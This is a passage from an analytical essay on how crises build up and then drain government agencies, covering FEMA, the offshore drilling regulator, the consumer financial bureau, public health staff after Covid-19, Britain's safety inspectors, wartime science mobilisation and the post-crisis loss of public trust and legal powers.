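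The Senate committee wanted to abolish FEMA and build its replacement inside the same department. Congress kept the agency. In 2006 it gave FEMA back its preparedness work, required future heads to have emergency management experience, and barred the department from stripping the agency's functions again. These changes undid part of the response to the September 11 attacks, but Congress made them only after Hurricane Katrina.

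### The offshore drilling regulator

Before 2010 a single agency in the Interior Department leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed safety on the rigs, so its officials had a reason not to slow drilling. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within weeks the department decided to split the three jobs among separate bureaus, and in October 2011 it opened the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

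The split gave the safety regulator more independence but did not add inspectors or improve its methods. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) reports that the bureau still had not fully fixed the failings in accident investigation, environmental compliance checks and enforcement that investigators identified after the explosion. An internal restructuring that began in 2013 was unfinished, and the bureau had no defined criteria for deciding when to take action against a company. According to Petroleum News, the bureau acknowledged in its own plans that this made enforcement inconsistent and left companies unsure what to expect. Petroleum News also mentions staffing shortfalls. Recruitment was always going to be hard because engineers who understand offshore wells can usually earn more working for drilling companies.

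In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its High-Risk List, which identifies the federal programmes most in need of repair. The next month it blamed some of the delay on the bureau's leaders, who had made little effort to use their own staff's ideas. For example, they began designing a system in 2012 to direct inspections to the most dangerous platforms, and were still pilot-testing it in 2016. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*, GAO's Franklin Rusco told a House subcommittee that headquarters mistrusted its regional offices, particularly the one for the Gulf of Mexico, and relied on outside consultants instead.

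Rusco's remark points to a problem that many new regulators probably share. The people who knew most about Gulf drilling had worked for the discredited agency. The new leaders risked keeping the agency's old habits if they listened to these people, but without them would lose most of the expertise they had.

The bureau eventually improved. It worked through more than 180 reforms, each with a deadline and somebody responsible for it, and in 2021, about ten years after the bureau opened, GAO took the restructuring off its High Risk List. Energy Workforce welcomed the change in *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List*.

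Enforcement remained weak in at least one area, the cleanup of disused offshore equipment. Companies have to plug old wells and remove old platforms by set deadlines, but more than 75% of this equipment in the Gulf was overdue, including over 2,700 wells and 500 platforms, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* (2024). GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024) describes the bureau's citations and orders as essentially warnings, and found that the bureau rarely imposed fines. Companies that can save millions of dollars by ignoring these warnings have little reason to comply.

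### The consumer bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau became an effective regulator and then lost much of its ability. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed it in 2007, before the worst of the financial crisis, arguing that mortgages deserved the same kind of safety checks as microwave ovens. Several agencies had shared the task of protecting borrowers, and reformers thought they had done it badly. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, moved most of this work to the new bureau, which opened in 2011.

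The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's designers tried to protect it from politics. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, funded it, so Congress didn't set its budget each year, and the president could dismiss its director only for cause. The Supreme Court struck down the limit on dismissal in 2020 but upheld the funding arrangement in 2024.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote new rules for mortgages and began examining lenders. After Donald Trump became president in 2017, he put Mick Mulvaney, who had once called the bureau a "sick, sad joke", in charge of it. In 2018 Congress repealed the bureau's policy on car loans and loosened the rules for smaller banks. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, concluded in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) that the banking industry had left the bureau weak and inactive, a state he called a "deep freeze". When Joe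 Biden took office, the bureau went back to suing banks and writing rules. Up to that point, its strength had depended more on who was president than on how much time had passed since the 2008 financial crisis.

Trump's second term has changed the bureau much more. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has started one enforcement case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year previously. The bureau says it is reducing the burden on firms and respecting the limits of its legal authority. It also plans to leave more supervision to the states, but has stopped taking part in joint examinations with them. It did not answer GAO's questions about trends in its supervision, so Congress knows little about the effects.

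Between January 2025 and July 2026 the bureau lost 679 employees, almost 40% of its staff, through retirements and voluntary departures. In 2026 its leaders proposed cutting the workforce by 67%, or 1,152 full-time posts. By those figures, the bureau had about 1,700 staff when Trump returned to office, and the proposed cut would leave it with fewer than 600.

The courts have delayed the layoffs. In June an appeals court blocked the bureau from making the cuts immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). In July the bureau and its union agreed to postpone them until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Trump's nominee told senators that he had an open mind about how many people the agency needed (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).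 But blocking layoffs doesn't keep discouraged examiners from quitting, and hundreds had already left.

### Why attention fades and lobbying continues

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs proposed an "issue-attention cycle" to explain why the public often loses interest in a problem before it is solved. At first only specialists care about it. Then something dramatic alarms the public, and people feel confident that the government can fix the problem. In the third stage they realise what a solution would cost and what they would have to give up. Some become discouraged, others feel threatened by the changes and many just get bored, so interest declines. In the final stage another problem has replaced it in the news, though the agencies and programmes founded while enthusiasm was high may survive.

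Downs based the theory on impressions, mainly of environmental policy. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it by counting 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas compared before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. The paper concluded that the cycle is lopsided, because government does not go back to ignoring a problem once it has set up bodies to deal with it.

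Their counts support this less firmly than the average suggests. The first period in the data covers only seven years and the last more than twelve. If we adjust for that, defence and welfare still had far more activity after their peaks, but transport, one of the five areas they compared, had less. So did housing, which they left out. Reorganisation is also a poor measure of ability, because moving FEMA into a new department would count as activity whether it made FEMA better or worse.

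Downs's theory explains why the pressure for strict regulation weakens. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) explains who pushes against such regulation. Coffee describes a "regulatory sine curve" in which a crash produces a reform law, officials carry it out half-heartedly, enforcement becomes timid, and finally the legislature trims the law.

Coffee takes his explanation from Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise better than large groups whose members each have a little. Suppose a rule costs ten banks $100 million a year each and saves 100 million customers $15 a year each. The customers gain $1.5 billion and the banks lose $1 billion, so the rule is worth having. But a bank that spends $5 million on lobbyists and gets the rule repealed saves twenty times that in the first year, while hardly any customer would give up an afternoon to save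 $15. A crisis temporarily changes this because angry voters reward politicians who organise them, but the banks still have $100 million a year each at stake when the anger fades.

The attempt to control bankers' bonuses followed this pattern closely. Citigroup lost $27.7 billion in 2008 and still created a bonus pool of $5.33 billion. Dodd-Frank required regulators to discourage pay that rewarded dangerous risks. They proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 that would have made senior executives at the biggest banks wait up to four years for as much as 60% of their incentive pay. Bankers resisted both versions and the regulators adopted neither, so the effort failed without Congress having to repeal anything. Coffee considers this the most important defeat for the reform, and it happened before Trump took office.

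Large banks also got the law changed. Dodd-Frank applied its strictest supervision to banks with assets above $50 billion, and in 2018 Congress raised the threshold in stages to $250 billion. Coffee accepted that the original figure was probably too low, but warned that Countrywide, the biggest subprime mortgage lender before the crisis, would have fallen between the two thresholds. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion in assets, collapsed in two days. Its collapse supports Coffee's warning, though tougher supervision might not have saved it. The bank failed because interest rates had risen, and the standard stress tests of the time mostly assumed they would fall.

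Some laws decline much faster than others, and a theory of decline also has to explain why. The American banking and securities laws of the 1930s lasted about fifty years without major changes, while Congress and the regulators began loosening Dodd-Frank within a few years. Coffee suggests that the crash of 1929 had more obvious villains and that the laws targeted them. In 2008 the danger was that one bank's failure would bring down others, which is harder to picture and to stay angry about. Lobbyists could also promise that looser rules would make loans easier to get, which most people like.

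Europe responded more slowly to the same crisis, but by 2018 it had undone much less of its response. Coffee argues this is because no single party can win control of the European Union, so lobbyists can't change its direction by winning over one government. He concedes that Europe may simply have been at an earlier stage of the same cycle.

### Whether laws passed in a panic are bad laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks the greater danger is that bad rules survive. Her *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005) attacked the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* extends the criticism to Dodd-Frank. She argues that legislators feel they have to act before anyone knows what caused the crisis, so they adopt proposals already written for a different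 problem. The mistakes last because American laws are hard to repeal as well as hard to pass.

Sarbanes-Oxley, for example, required auditors to vouch for companies' internal financial controls. Congress took the idea from a 1991 banking law, and according to Romano nobody analysed what it would cost companies of other sizes and kinds. Congress did not exempt even the smallest firms until eight years later.

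Dodd-Frank left most of the details to regulators and required them to write 398 new rules. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, reports that after four years they had finished 52% of the rules and had not yet proposed 24%. The law did little about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies whose rescue had cost taxpayers heavily, but it required manufacturers to disclose whether their minerals came from war zones.

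Coffee agrees that crisis laws contain mistakes, but he thinks a legislature that waits for calm and better information will probably pass nothing, because the industry can block reform in normal times. He also thinks an overly strict law is more likely to be fixed than a missing one, since firms will complain about a strict law until somebody changes it, as they did with the audit rule, while nobody with comparable resources lobbies for a law that doesn't exist.

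Romano proposes giving crisis laws a sunset clause, with a vote on renewal after five or six years and advice from an independent panel. Coffee objects that by then the public would have stopped paying attention and the industry would control the outcome. Romano replies that trade unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby all year round, and that businesses often disagree with one another. She also accuses Coffee of inconsistency, since he claims both that industry captures the regulators and that regulators correct a law's mistakes.

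The inconsistency is smaller than it looks, because firms lobby against rules that cost them money, whether mistaken or not. The same pressure can remove a pointless audit requirement and a useful limit on bonuses. Experience with sunset clauses mildly supports Romano. In the late 1970s, 35 American states passed laws that made agencies justify their existence periodically. The reviews led states to close some minor bodies but no major ones, and often improved how agencies worked. Many states later dropped the reviews because they took so much time and money. Romano admits that the research is limited. Also, few of those agencies faced an opponent as rich as the banking industry.

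One of Romano's own examples also weakens the case against legislating in a panic. Expert regulators spent six years negotiating the Basel II agreement on how much capital banks must hold, with no crisis to hurry them. Romano argues that the Basel rules encouraged banks worldwide to buy the mortgage securities that then collapsed, which she attributes to the speed at which finance changes and to political bargaining between countries. But if experts with plenty of time can make such a serious mistake, waiting for calm does not guarantee a better law. Whether the ready-made proposal fits the problem seems to matter more. Licensing of new drugs closed the gap that the elixir poisonings had exposed, while the consumer bureau, as Coffee says, was never meant to stop one bank's failure from spreading.

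### What fades and what lasts

Romano describes crisis regulation as a one-way ratchet, much as Higgs describes emergency powers, while Coffee sees it weakening over time. Romano and Coffee are both writing about Dodd-Frank, and the evidence so far supports each of them on a different part of it. Most of the statute's text is still in force, which fits Romano's view. The consumer bureau has kept nearly all its legal powers but hardly uses them and has lost much of its expertise, which fits Coffee's.

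Powers gained in a crisis are also much more likely to last when they apply to scattered or unsuspecting people than when they apply to large companies. Sanctions and secret surveillance have lasted partly because few voters notice their effects. A regulator's powers, by contrast, fall on an industry that knows exactly what they cost, and a president who sympathises with that industry can appoint an agency head who doesn't want to use them.

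Some regulators founded in a crisis have lasted. Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed, to guarantee people's savings. It has an independent income, because the banks pay for the insurance. It also has a constituency in the tens of millions of depositors who would notice at once if the guarantee disappeared. The banks benefit too, because the guarantee leads customers to trust a small bank they know nothing about. The big banks fought the plan in 1933, but once it was running, few wanted to compete without it. Airlines, drug companies and nuclear operators have a similar interest in a regulator the public trusts.

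Independent funding looks like the weakest of these protections. In 2025 Congress cut the maximum that the consumer bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. Later that year the bureau's own leaders argued that they could not legally draw any more money because the Federal Reserve was running at a loss. A judge rejected the argument. Income from outside the annual budget helps an agency only if its leaders want to spend it and Congress leaves the arrangement alone. Coffee's proposal for a permanent watchdog, which would review financial rules and be funded by industry fees, has the same weakness, and he acknowledges that Congress could abolish it at any time.

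A constituency helps an agency more if it includes people whom politicians can't ignore. Every member of Congress may one day need FEMA to send help to their district, which is probably one reason Congress rebuilt the agency after Katrina. Borrowers far outnumber hurricane victims, but few of them know when the consumer bureau has saved them money.

Part of the industry did defend the bureau rules it relied on. In 2023, when the Supreme Court was considering whether the bureau's funding was constitutional, trade associations for mortgage lenders, home builders and estate agents warned the Court not to cast doubt on the bureau's mortgage rules, though they took no side on whether the funding was lawful. Lenders had built their business around the rules, and following them protects lenders from some lawsuits.

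## How crises drain expertise from government

The consumer bureau lost its staff because a president wanted a smaller agency. In a crisis, a government can lose experts even when nobody wants them gone. Specialists burn out, or resign after threats from the public. Ministers dismiss officials to show that someone has been held accountable for a failure. After the emergency, the treasury cuts budgets to deal with the resulting debt, and companies offer experienced people better pay. Other experts stay but spend years on urgent work while their usual work goes undone.

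People leave government in ordinary years, so a large number of departures after a crisis doesn't prove that the crisis caused them. In the best-known recent case, American public health during Covid-19, the crisis's role in the departures is less clear than it seemed from the headlines.

### Public health staff and Covid-19

State and local health departments in the United States trace outbreaks, run vaccination clinics and inspect restaurants. A team led by J. P. Leider compared surveys of their staff from 2017 and 2021 and found that 46% of about 150,000 employees had left by 2021 (McDill, 2023, *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left their jobs*). The figure was 74% for those aged 35 or under and 77% for those with five years' service or less. The team warned that as many as 129,000 people could leave by 2025 if the trend continued.

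Two snapshots can't show when people left, so they can't confirm McDill's claim that the pandemic accelerated a mass exodus. More than half of the period had passed before the virus reached the United States. A steady loss of about 14% a year, which sounds much less like an exodus, is enough to lose 46% of a workforce in four years. Some of these people probably moved to another health department, in which case the government kept their skills.

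Public health departments were already in trouble before 2020. *Determinants of workplace perceptions among federal, state, and local public health staff* describes steep budget cuts and a shrinking workforce, and cites an estimate that up to 100,000 people would leave between 2016 and 2020 if everyone expected to retire did so. But turnover doesn't seem to have been rising. *Public health workforce survey data (2016–2021) related to employee turnover* reports that the average state health agency lost about 318 employees in the 2016 financial year and 296 in 2018. The pandemic may well have increased departures, but yearly figures would be needed to show by how much.

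There is better evidence that the pandemic exhausted staff and took them away from their normal jobs. *Workplace Perceptions and Experiences Related to COVID-19 Response Efforts* (Hare Bork, Robins and colleagues, 2022) found that 72% of public health staff had worked on the response between March 2020 and January 2022. Deloitte's *What the pandemic can teach us about building resilient public health workforce* summarises the same survey, in which workers reported symptoms of post-traumatic stress, executives mentioned bullying and harassment, and employees at every level gave the pandemic as a reason they might leave.

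The Associated Press and Kaiser Health News counted at least 181 state and local health leaders who resigned, retired or lost their jobs between April and December 2020. Some would have retired anyway, but many had faced threats or fallen out with politicians over pandemic restrictions.

### What temporary money rebuilt

In 2021 the Biden administration committed $7.4 billion to recruiting and training public health workers, but new recruits could not replace colleagues who remembered how their department worked in a normal year. Boston University's *PH WINS 2024* (2025) reports that 54% of staff in the 2024 survey had been at their agency for five years or less, so most had arrived since about the time the pandemic began. Either high turnover or a burst of new hiring would produce that figure, and the departments had both. The published survey results don't identify the posts the $7.4 billion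 paid for, so they can't show how many it created or how many lasted.

The money was also temporary. In March 2025 the Trump administration tried to cancel about $11 billion of pandemic-era health grants, but courts blocked part of the cut. The de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026) found that 41% of staff thought their unit's budget was worse than in 2024. Among those planning to leave, 22% gave job instability as a main reason, twice the share in 2024. Among employees aged 61 or over, who probably have the most experience, 23% planned to retire within a year, up from 11%.

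These recent losses followed political decisions made five years after Covid-19 arrived, so they do not count as exhaustion from the pandemic. The pandemic may have contributed indirectly by turning many voters against health officials. That backlash also led some states to limit health departments' legal powers.

Morale has also held up better than the figures on strain suggest. About 27% of staff were considering leaving within a year in 2021, and about 25% in both 2024 and 2026. In the latest survey, 81% were at least as satisfied with their jobs as in 2024, though 35% said their burnout had got worse. But the foundation invited only people who had answered the 2024 survey, and 36% of them replied. The latest survey probably missed many who had already left government, who may have been the unhappiest.

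### When officials take the blame

Governments often respond to a failure by removing whoever was in charge. The head of FEMA resigned two weeks after Hurricane Katrina. The director of the American offshore drilling regulator lost her job about five weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, and Japan replaced three senior nuclear officials in the summer after Fukushima.

Replacing a few people at the top need not deprive an agency of much expertise, and may add some. Michael Brown, who led FEMA during Hurricane Katrina, had spent the 1990s working for an Arabian horse association, so replacing him probably removed little expertise. Blame does more damage when it spreads to the technical staff. The offshore regulator's new leaders mistrusted the agency's Gulf of Mexico office, and the government lost the use of much of what the staff there knew, even without dismissing them.

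### Britain's safety inspectors after 2008

A crisis can also lead to budget cuts at an agency that played no part in it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects workplaces from building sites to oil refineries. The banking crash of 2008 left the government with a large deficit, and the coalition that took office in 2010 responded with deep spending cuts. Eurofound's *Government cuts health and safety inspections* describes a plan to cut 35% from HSE's budget by 2014–15 and end automatic inspections in low- and medium-risk industries.

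Prospect, the union for HSE's inspectors and scientists, later added up the effects in *HSE under pressure* (2023). Its figures, given below, exclude the money and staff that HSE received for new duties after 2010.

| | 2010 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant, in 2021–22 prices | £286 million | £164 million | −43% |
| All staff | 3,700 | 2,400 | −35% |
| Inspectors | 1,187 | 974 | −18% |

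The crash can't explain all of HSE's decline, because much of it came earlier. HSE had 1,651 inspectors in 2003, so it lost more than twice as many in the seven years before 2010 as in the twelve years after. Moving rail safety to another regulator may account for some of the earlier loss. Personnel Today (2006) reported that HSE was already planning to shed 250 to 350 jobs to stay within its budget. According to the Chartered Society of Physiotherapy, inspections had fallen by 69% over about a decade by the time the cuts began.

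Governments of both main parties wanted to reduce the burden of regulation on business, and the deficit gave them another reason. Other countries went through the same crash, but only Romania, out of 22 countries, cut its inspectors by more than Britain after 2010, according to research by European trade unions cited in The Independent. The crisis made some kind of cuts likely, but it did not determine that they would fall on safety inspectors.

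HSE lost much of its experience because it went long periods without hiring. Its chief executive, Sarah Albon, told MPs that more than a decade earlier there were long periods when it could not recruit any new inspectors. When it began recruiting again, it had too few experienced people to teach the recruits. In 2013 its main inspection divisions had about nine qualified inspectors for each trainee, and by 2022 they had fewer than two. Albon put the ratio at almost one to one in the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

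Prospect and Albon disagree about how much pay matters. The union says that many staff have taken real pay cuts of 20 to 25% since the early 2000s and that experienced inspectors are leaving for private companies. Albon says HSE retains its staff well and that past hiring freezes and an ageing workforce are larger problems, but she admitted that HSE can't always match salaries in industries such as offshore oil and gas. Companies with the most hazardous sites pay fees that cover the full cost of regulating them, so money is less of a limit there, and she said the main constraint is finding enough skilled people.

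HSE also had less written guidance for new inspectors to rely on, because after a government review in 2011 it withdrew many detailed documents to reduce burdens on industry. Prospect says inspectors now more often have to work out from first principles what standard a company should meet, which takes longest for those with the least experience.

*HSE is broke* (Prospect and O'Neill, 2026) reports that inspections by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) fell from more than 25,000 a year just before 2010 to 20,200 in 2014/15 and 13,200 in 2024/25. They rose to 14,927 in 2025/26 (HSE, 2026). These counts exclude the most hazardous sites, where HSE moved some of its effort as money got tighter. Dropped investigations are stronger evidence of lost capacity. HSE lacked the resources for some investigations that its own rules required, and dropped two in 2016/17 and 389 in 2021/22, according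 to the British Safety Council's *A perfect storm*. The pandemic probably contributed to the later figure.

Deaths at work have nevertheless fallen. The British Safety Council's *Britain records lowest ever annual worker fatalities, HSE statistics show* reports 126 deaths for 2025/26, provisionally the lowest total outside the pandemic years, down from 217 twenty years earlier. Perhaps employers have learned to manage common dangers and need less supervision. The figure is weaker evidence about refineries and chemical plants, where a regulator could get worse for years before a rare accident exposed the decline.

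HSE has also had to share its experts with a regulator that Parliament created after another disaster. After the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017, the government made HSE responsible for the safety of tall buildings. Albon said HSE had to give the new regulator enough experienced people to succeed without taking too many from its other divisions. Newcomers filled most of the new regulator's posts, and it at first took around 30 weeks to consider an application to build.

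### Why experts return more slowly than money

Turning a recruit into an expert takes longer than restoring a budget or hiring staff. A legislature can restore a budget in one vote, and hiring can also be quick. HSE took under 16 weeks on average to recruit somebody in 2025/26.

Suppose an agency has 100 qualified inspectors and 10% of them leave each year. Training takes three years and half of the trainees drop out, so the agency hires 20 trainees every January to gain ten inspectors three years later. Then a budget cut stops all hiring for years 1 to 3, and full funding returns at the start of year 4. The agency can go back to hiring 20 trainees a year or try to catch up by hiring 40 in each of years 4 and 5.

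| End of year | Inspectors with normal hiring | Inspectors with catch-up hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 73 | 73 |
| 6 | 76 | 86 |
| 7 | 78 | 97 |
| 10 | 84 | 98 |

The freeze looks harmless for two years because people already in training keep qualifying. The number of inspectors is lowest two years after the budget recovers, when ministers may well think they have solved the problem. With normal hiring, the agency is still 16 inspectors short in year 10.

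Catch-up hiring closes most of the gap by year 7, but it first makes the agency less productive. At the start of year 6, the agency has about 77 trainees and only 73 inspectors to teach them, close to the ratio Albon described. If each trainee takes up a quarter of an inspector's time, teaching absorbs the work of 19 inspectors and leaves 54 for inspections, whereas it left 88 before the freeze.

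Higher turnover makes recovery harder. If 20% of inspectors left each year, the agency would need 40 trainees a year to keep 100 inspectors. The example also understates the difficulty, because it treats a newly qualified inspector as equal to one with twenty years' experience. Small technical bodies, including the US government's AI testing centre and its cybersecurity agency, have even less room to lose staff, and the cybersecurity agency has also had cuts.

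### How the Second World War drew scientists in

A crisis can also bring experts into government work quickly. In June 1940, as Germany was defeating France, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed to Roosevelt that civilian scientists work on military problems. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how an eight-person committee grew into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which had 1,500 personnel at its peak and spent $536 million on research. By October 1941, OSRD projects had involved 78% of America's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. The United States did not enter the war until December, so expecting danger was enough to mobilise them, which fits Besley and Persson's model.

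Most of these scientists never became government employees. OSRD signed contracts with universities and companies, which kept their staff and did the research in their own laboratories or in new ones, such as MIT's Radiation Laboratory for radar. It paid overheads as well as direct costs. It set the objective but let researchers choose the method. When several companies refused to give up control of their patents, OSRD let many contractors keep theirs in return for a free licence for military use. Experts could therefore work for the government without taking a pay cut or joining a bureaucracy.

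OSRD also had advantages that an ordinary agency lacks. Bush could go directly to the president, funding was almost unlimited, and the office could approve a project within a week. It had a survey of the country's laboratories and researchers, so it knew whom to ask. Scientists had friends and relatives in the forces, which gave them a strong reason to accept. Gross and Sampat warn that much of this history comes from participants with policies to promote, but the number of scientists involved is impressive by any account.

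Even this mobilisation drained expertise from elsewhere and partly used up knowledge and talent that had taken decades to accumulate. OSRD moved scientists from basic research to weapons and medicine, while the armed forces took students who would have replaced them. Time's *Bigger Better U.S. Science* reports an estimate by Bush's group that the war would deprive the country of 167,000 potential scientists and doctors.

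The Radiation Laboratory had nearly 3,900 staff in August 1945 and closed on 31 December, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*. A committee had already recommended in 1944 finding a way to keep outstanding scientists interested in military research after OSRD closed, a National Academies Press history reports. In the autumn of 1945 the Navy started a new research programme. It paid university scientists as OSRD wound down, to preserve some of what had been built during the war, according to Piore's *Investment in basic research*. The National Institutes of Health inherited OSRD's medical research, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over nuclear work.

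*America, Jump-started* finds that spending by the Office of Scientific Research and Development helped create clusters of technology companies, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The war therefore gave the government a lasting way to pay for outside expertise more than a large permanent staff of its own.

Contracting out technical work is less useful to a regulator than to an agency that wants something built. A company making radar for the Army could profit when the project succeeded, but a company under inspection may lose money if the inspector finds a fault. A regulator could pay universities to run independent tests, but it would still need its own experts to choose the tests and decide whether to believe the results. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) had such experts because scientists ran it at every level.

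## How crises cost governments trust and legal powers

An agency with excellent experts can still fail if people ignore its advice or the legislature takes away its powers. Danger tends to make people trust their leaders more at first, but this increase is usually brief. People also judge how the government handled the crisis, and a poor response can reduce their support for much longer.

Covid-19 showed several ways this happens. Some failures were obvious. In February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent laboratories a faulty test, which left the country barely able to track the virus for weeks. Other measures caused hardship whether or not they worked. By April 2020, about 3.9 billion people were under orders to stay at home, according to *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. The losses from lockdowns were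 easier to see than the benefits, because people knew when they had lost a business but nobody could identify whose lives had been saved.

American health officials also reversed their advice on masks, discouraging the public from wearing them in February 2020 and recommending them in April. They had reasons, including a shortage of masks for hospitals and new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, but the reversal made their later advice easier to dismiss. Politicians then took sides, and once a party opposes a measure, its supporters have a reason to distrust the officials who recommend it, however good the evidence is.

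### The lasting effect of epidemics

In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) tested whether epidemics do lasting damage by combining records of 47 epidemics since 1970 with Gallup surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries. The surveys ran from 2006 to 2018, before Covid-19. For each person, they calculated the average yearly share of the country's population affected by epidemics when that person was 18 to 25, an age at which earlier research suggests people form lasting political attitudes. They then compared people of different ages in the same country, allowing for the usual effects of age and year of birth.

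The people most heavily exposed to epidemics were 5.1 percentage points less likely than people with no exposure to have confidence in their national government, 6.2 points less likely to approve of the country's leader and 7.2 points less likely to think its elections honest. These differences are substantial, since about half of all respondents gave the favourable answer to each question. But they apply to the highest exposure in the data, where epidemics affected 3.2% of the population a year. By the same estimate, a tenth of that exposure would lower confidence in the government by only half a point.

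The loss of trust was up to four times larger among people aged 26 to 35 than in the full sample, and it took about two decades to fade. People who lived through an epidemic earlier or later in life showed no comparable effect. However, the study compares age groups, so it could miss a loss of trust that everyone in a country shared.

The exposed group trusted other people and non-political institutions, except the health system, as much as anyone else did, which suggests that they blamed the government's handling of the disease. The effect was more than twice as large among people whose government at the time was weak, meaning divided, short of votes in the legislature or unpopular. Eichengreen and colleagues had no international record of how governments responded to past epidemics, so they looked at Covid-19 instead and found that stronger governments had acted faster. This evidence is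 indirect, because a government's speed in 2020 is a poor guide to how its predecessors handled cholera. People who had lived through epidemics also earned less and were less likely to have a job, which could by itself have lowered their trust in politics.

An epidemic can also raise trust. Eichengreen and colleagues cite research by Flückiger and others on the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Trust in parliament, the president and the police rose more in the regions that Ebola hit harder, and the gain was larger where the government had responded well.

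Trust in scientists can fall separately from trust in politicians. *Revenge of the Experts* (Eichengreen, Aksoy and Saka, 2020) used a 2018 survey of more than 75,000 people in 138 countries. People exposed to epidemics regarded science as highly as others did, but they trusted scientists less and were more doubtful about the benefits of their work. The decline came from people with little scientific education, and the paper attributes it to inconsistent communication during past epidemics. Exposed people also had more negative views of vaccines and vaccinated fewer of their children. A health department that depends on parents to bring children in for vaccination therefore lost some capacity without any change in its budget or the law.

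### Elections after financial crises

Financial crises reduce support for whoever governs. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) compares the years after banking crises with other years, using the results of 827 parliamentary elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. Its data on extremist parties begin in 1919. On average, far-right parties won about 6% of the vote in the five years before a crisis and about 10% in the five years after. With economic conditions taken into account, their vote rose by around 30%. Far-left parties made no similar gain.

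Since the Second World War, governing parties have also had a vote share 4.4 points lower than usual in the five years after a crisis, and parliaments have contained about one more party. The study counted whichever parties were in government after each election, so the lower share reflects weaker new governments as well as voters punishing the parties in charge when the banks failed. Strikes, riots and demonstrations rose from about 1.2 a year to just under three.

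Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and even severe slumps without a banking crisis did much less political damage. Most of the changes faded within ten years. Before the Second World War, crises did not reduce governments' vote shares.

Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2013), in *Resolving Debt Overhang*, found a similar pattern in a sample that includes poorer countries. They compared the five years before each crisis with the five years after. Banking crises cut the government's vote share by more than six points, from an average of 56%, and raised the opposition's by eight. In surveys covering 60 countries, the share of people who placed themselves in the political centre fell after three of the four types of crisis studied. One reason may be that a crash sets debtors against creditors. A bank can easily forgive a bad loan in good times, but in a crisis, when borrowers most need the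 help, doing so may bankrupt the bank.

The evidence that weak governments pass fewer reforms is much poorer. Mian and colleagues used an index that scores how far governments have liberalised seven areas of financial policy, such as bank supervision and interest rate controls. Policy often changed after a crisis, but usually by less than a tenth of the scale. After banking crises, the changes included tighter control of credit and more state ownership of banks. Large reforms were too rare for the researchers to determine whether crises made them more or less likely.

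The American response to the crash of 2008 suggests that a government may have a year or two to create a regulator before the same crisis makes it too weak to do so. Voters gave the Democrats the presidency and large majorities in Congress in November 2008, and the Dodd-Frank Act became law in July 2010. Four months later the Democrats lost the House.

### Laws against health officials

Legislatures can respond to a loss of trust by reducing the government's legal authority, as many American states did after Covid-19. Between January 2021 and May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health powers and passed 191, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023). Of the new laws, 65 reduced emergency authority and 17 expanded it. Thirty, which may overlap with these, stopped local governments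 from using particular measures such as mask mandates.

The number of states involved depends on which restrictions are counted. By May 2022, 21 states had limited the emergency orders of governors or state health officials, according to *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022). Fourteen states had restricted local officials as well as the governor and state agencies (Center for Public Health Law Research, 2022). Using a broader definition, a Washington Post analysis quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Restrictions on state public health authorities* (2023) found at least 30 states, nearly all with Republican legislatures.

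The restrictions vary a good deal, as examples from Scientific American, The Nation's Health, Marginal Revolution and ASTHO's *Policy Trends Shaping Infectious Disease Prevention in 2026* show. (ASTHO is the association of state health officials.)

| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| Early expiry | Florida's local emergency orders end after seven days unless local politicians vote to extend them |
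| Veto by legislators | Ohio's legislature can cancel the governor's or health department's orders on infectious disease |
| Ban on one measure | North Dakota's state officials cannot order people to wear masks |
| Loss of general powers | Utah's health departments can no longer ban gatherings or impose quarantine through emergency "orders of constraint" |
| Weaker enforcement | Kansas no longer requires the police to help enforce health orders |

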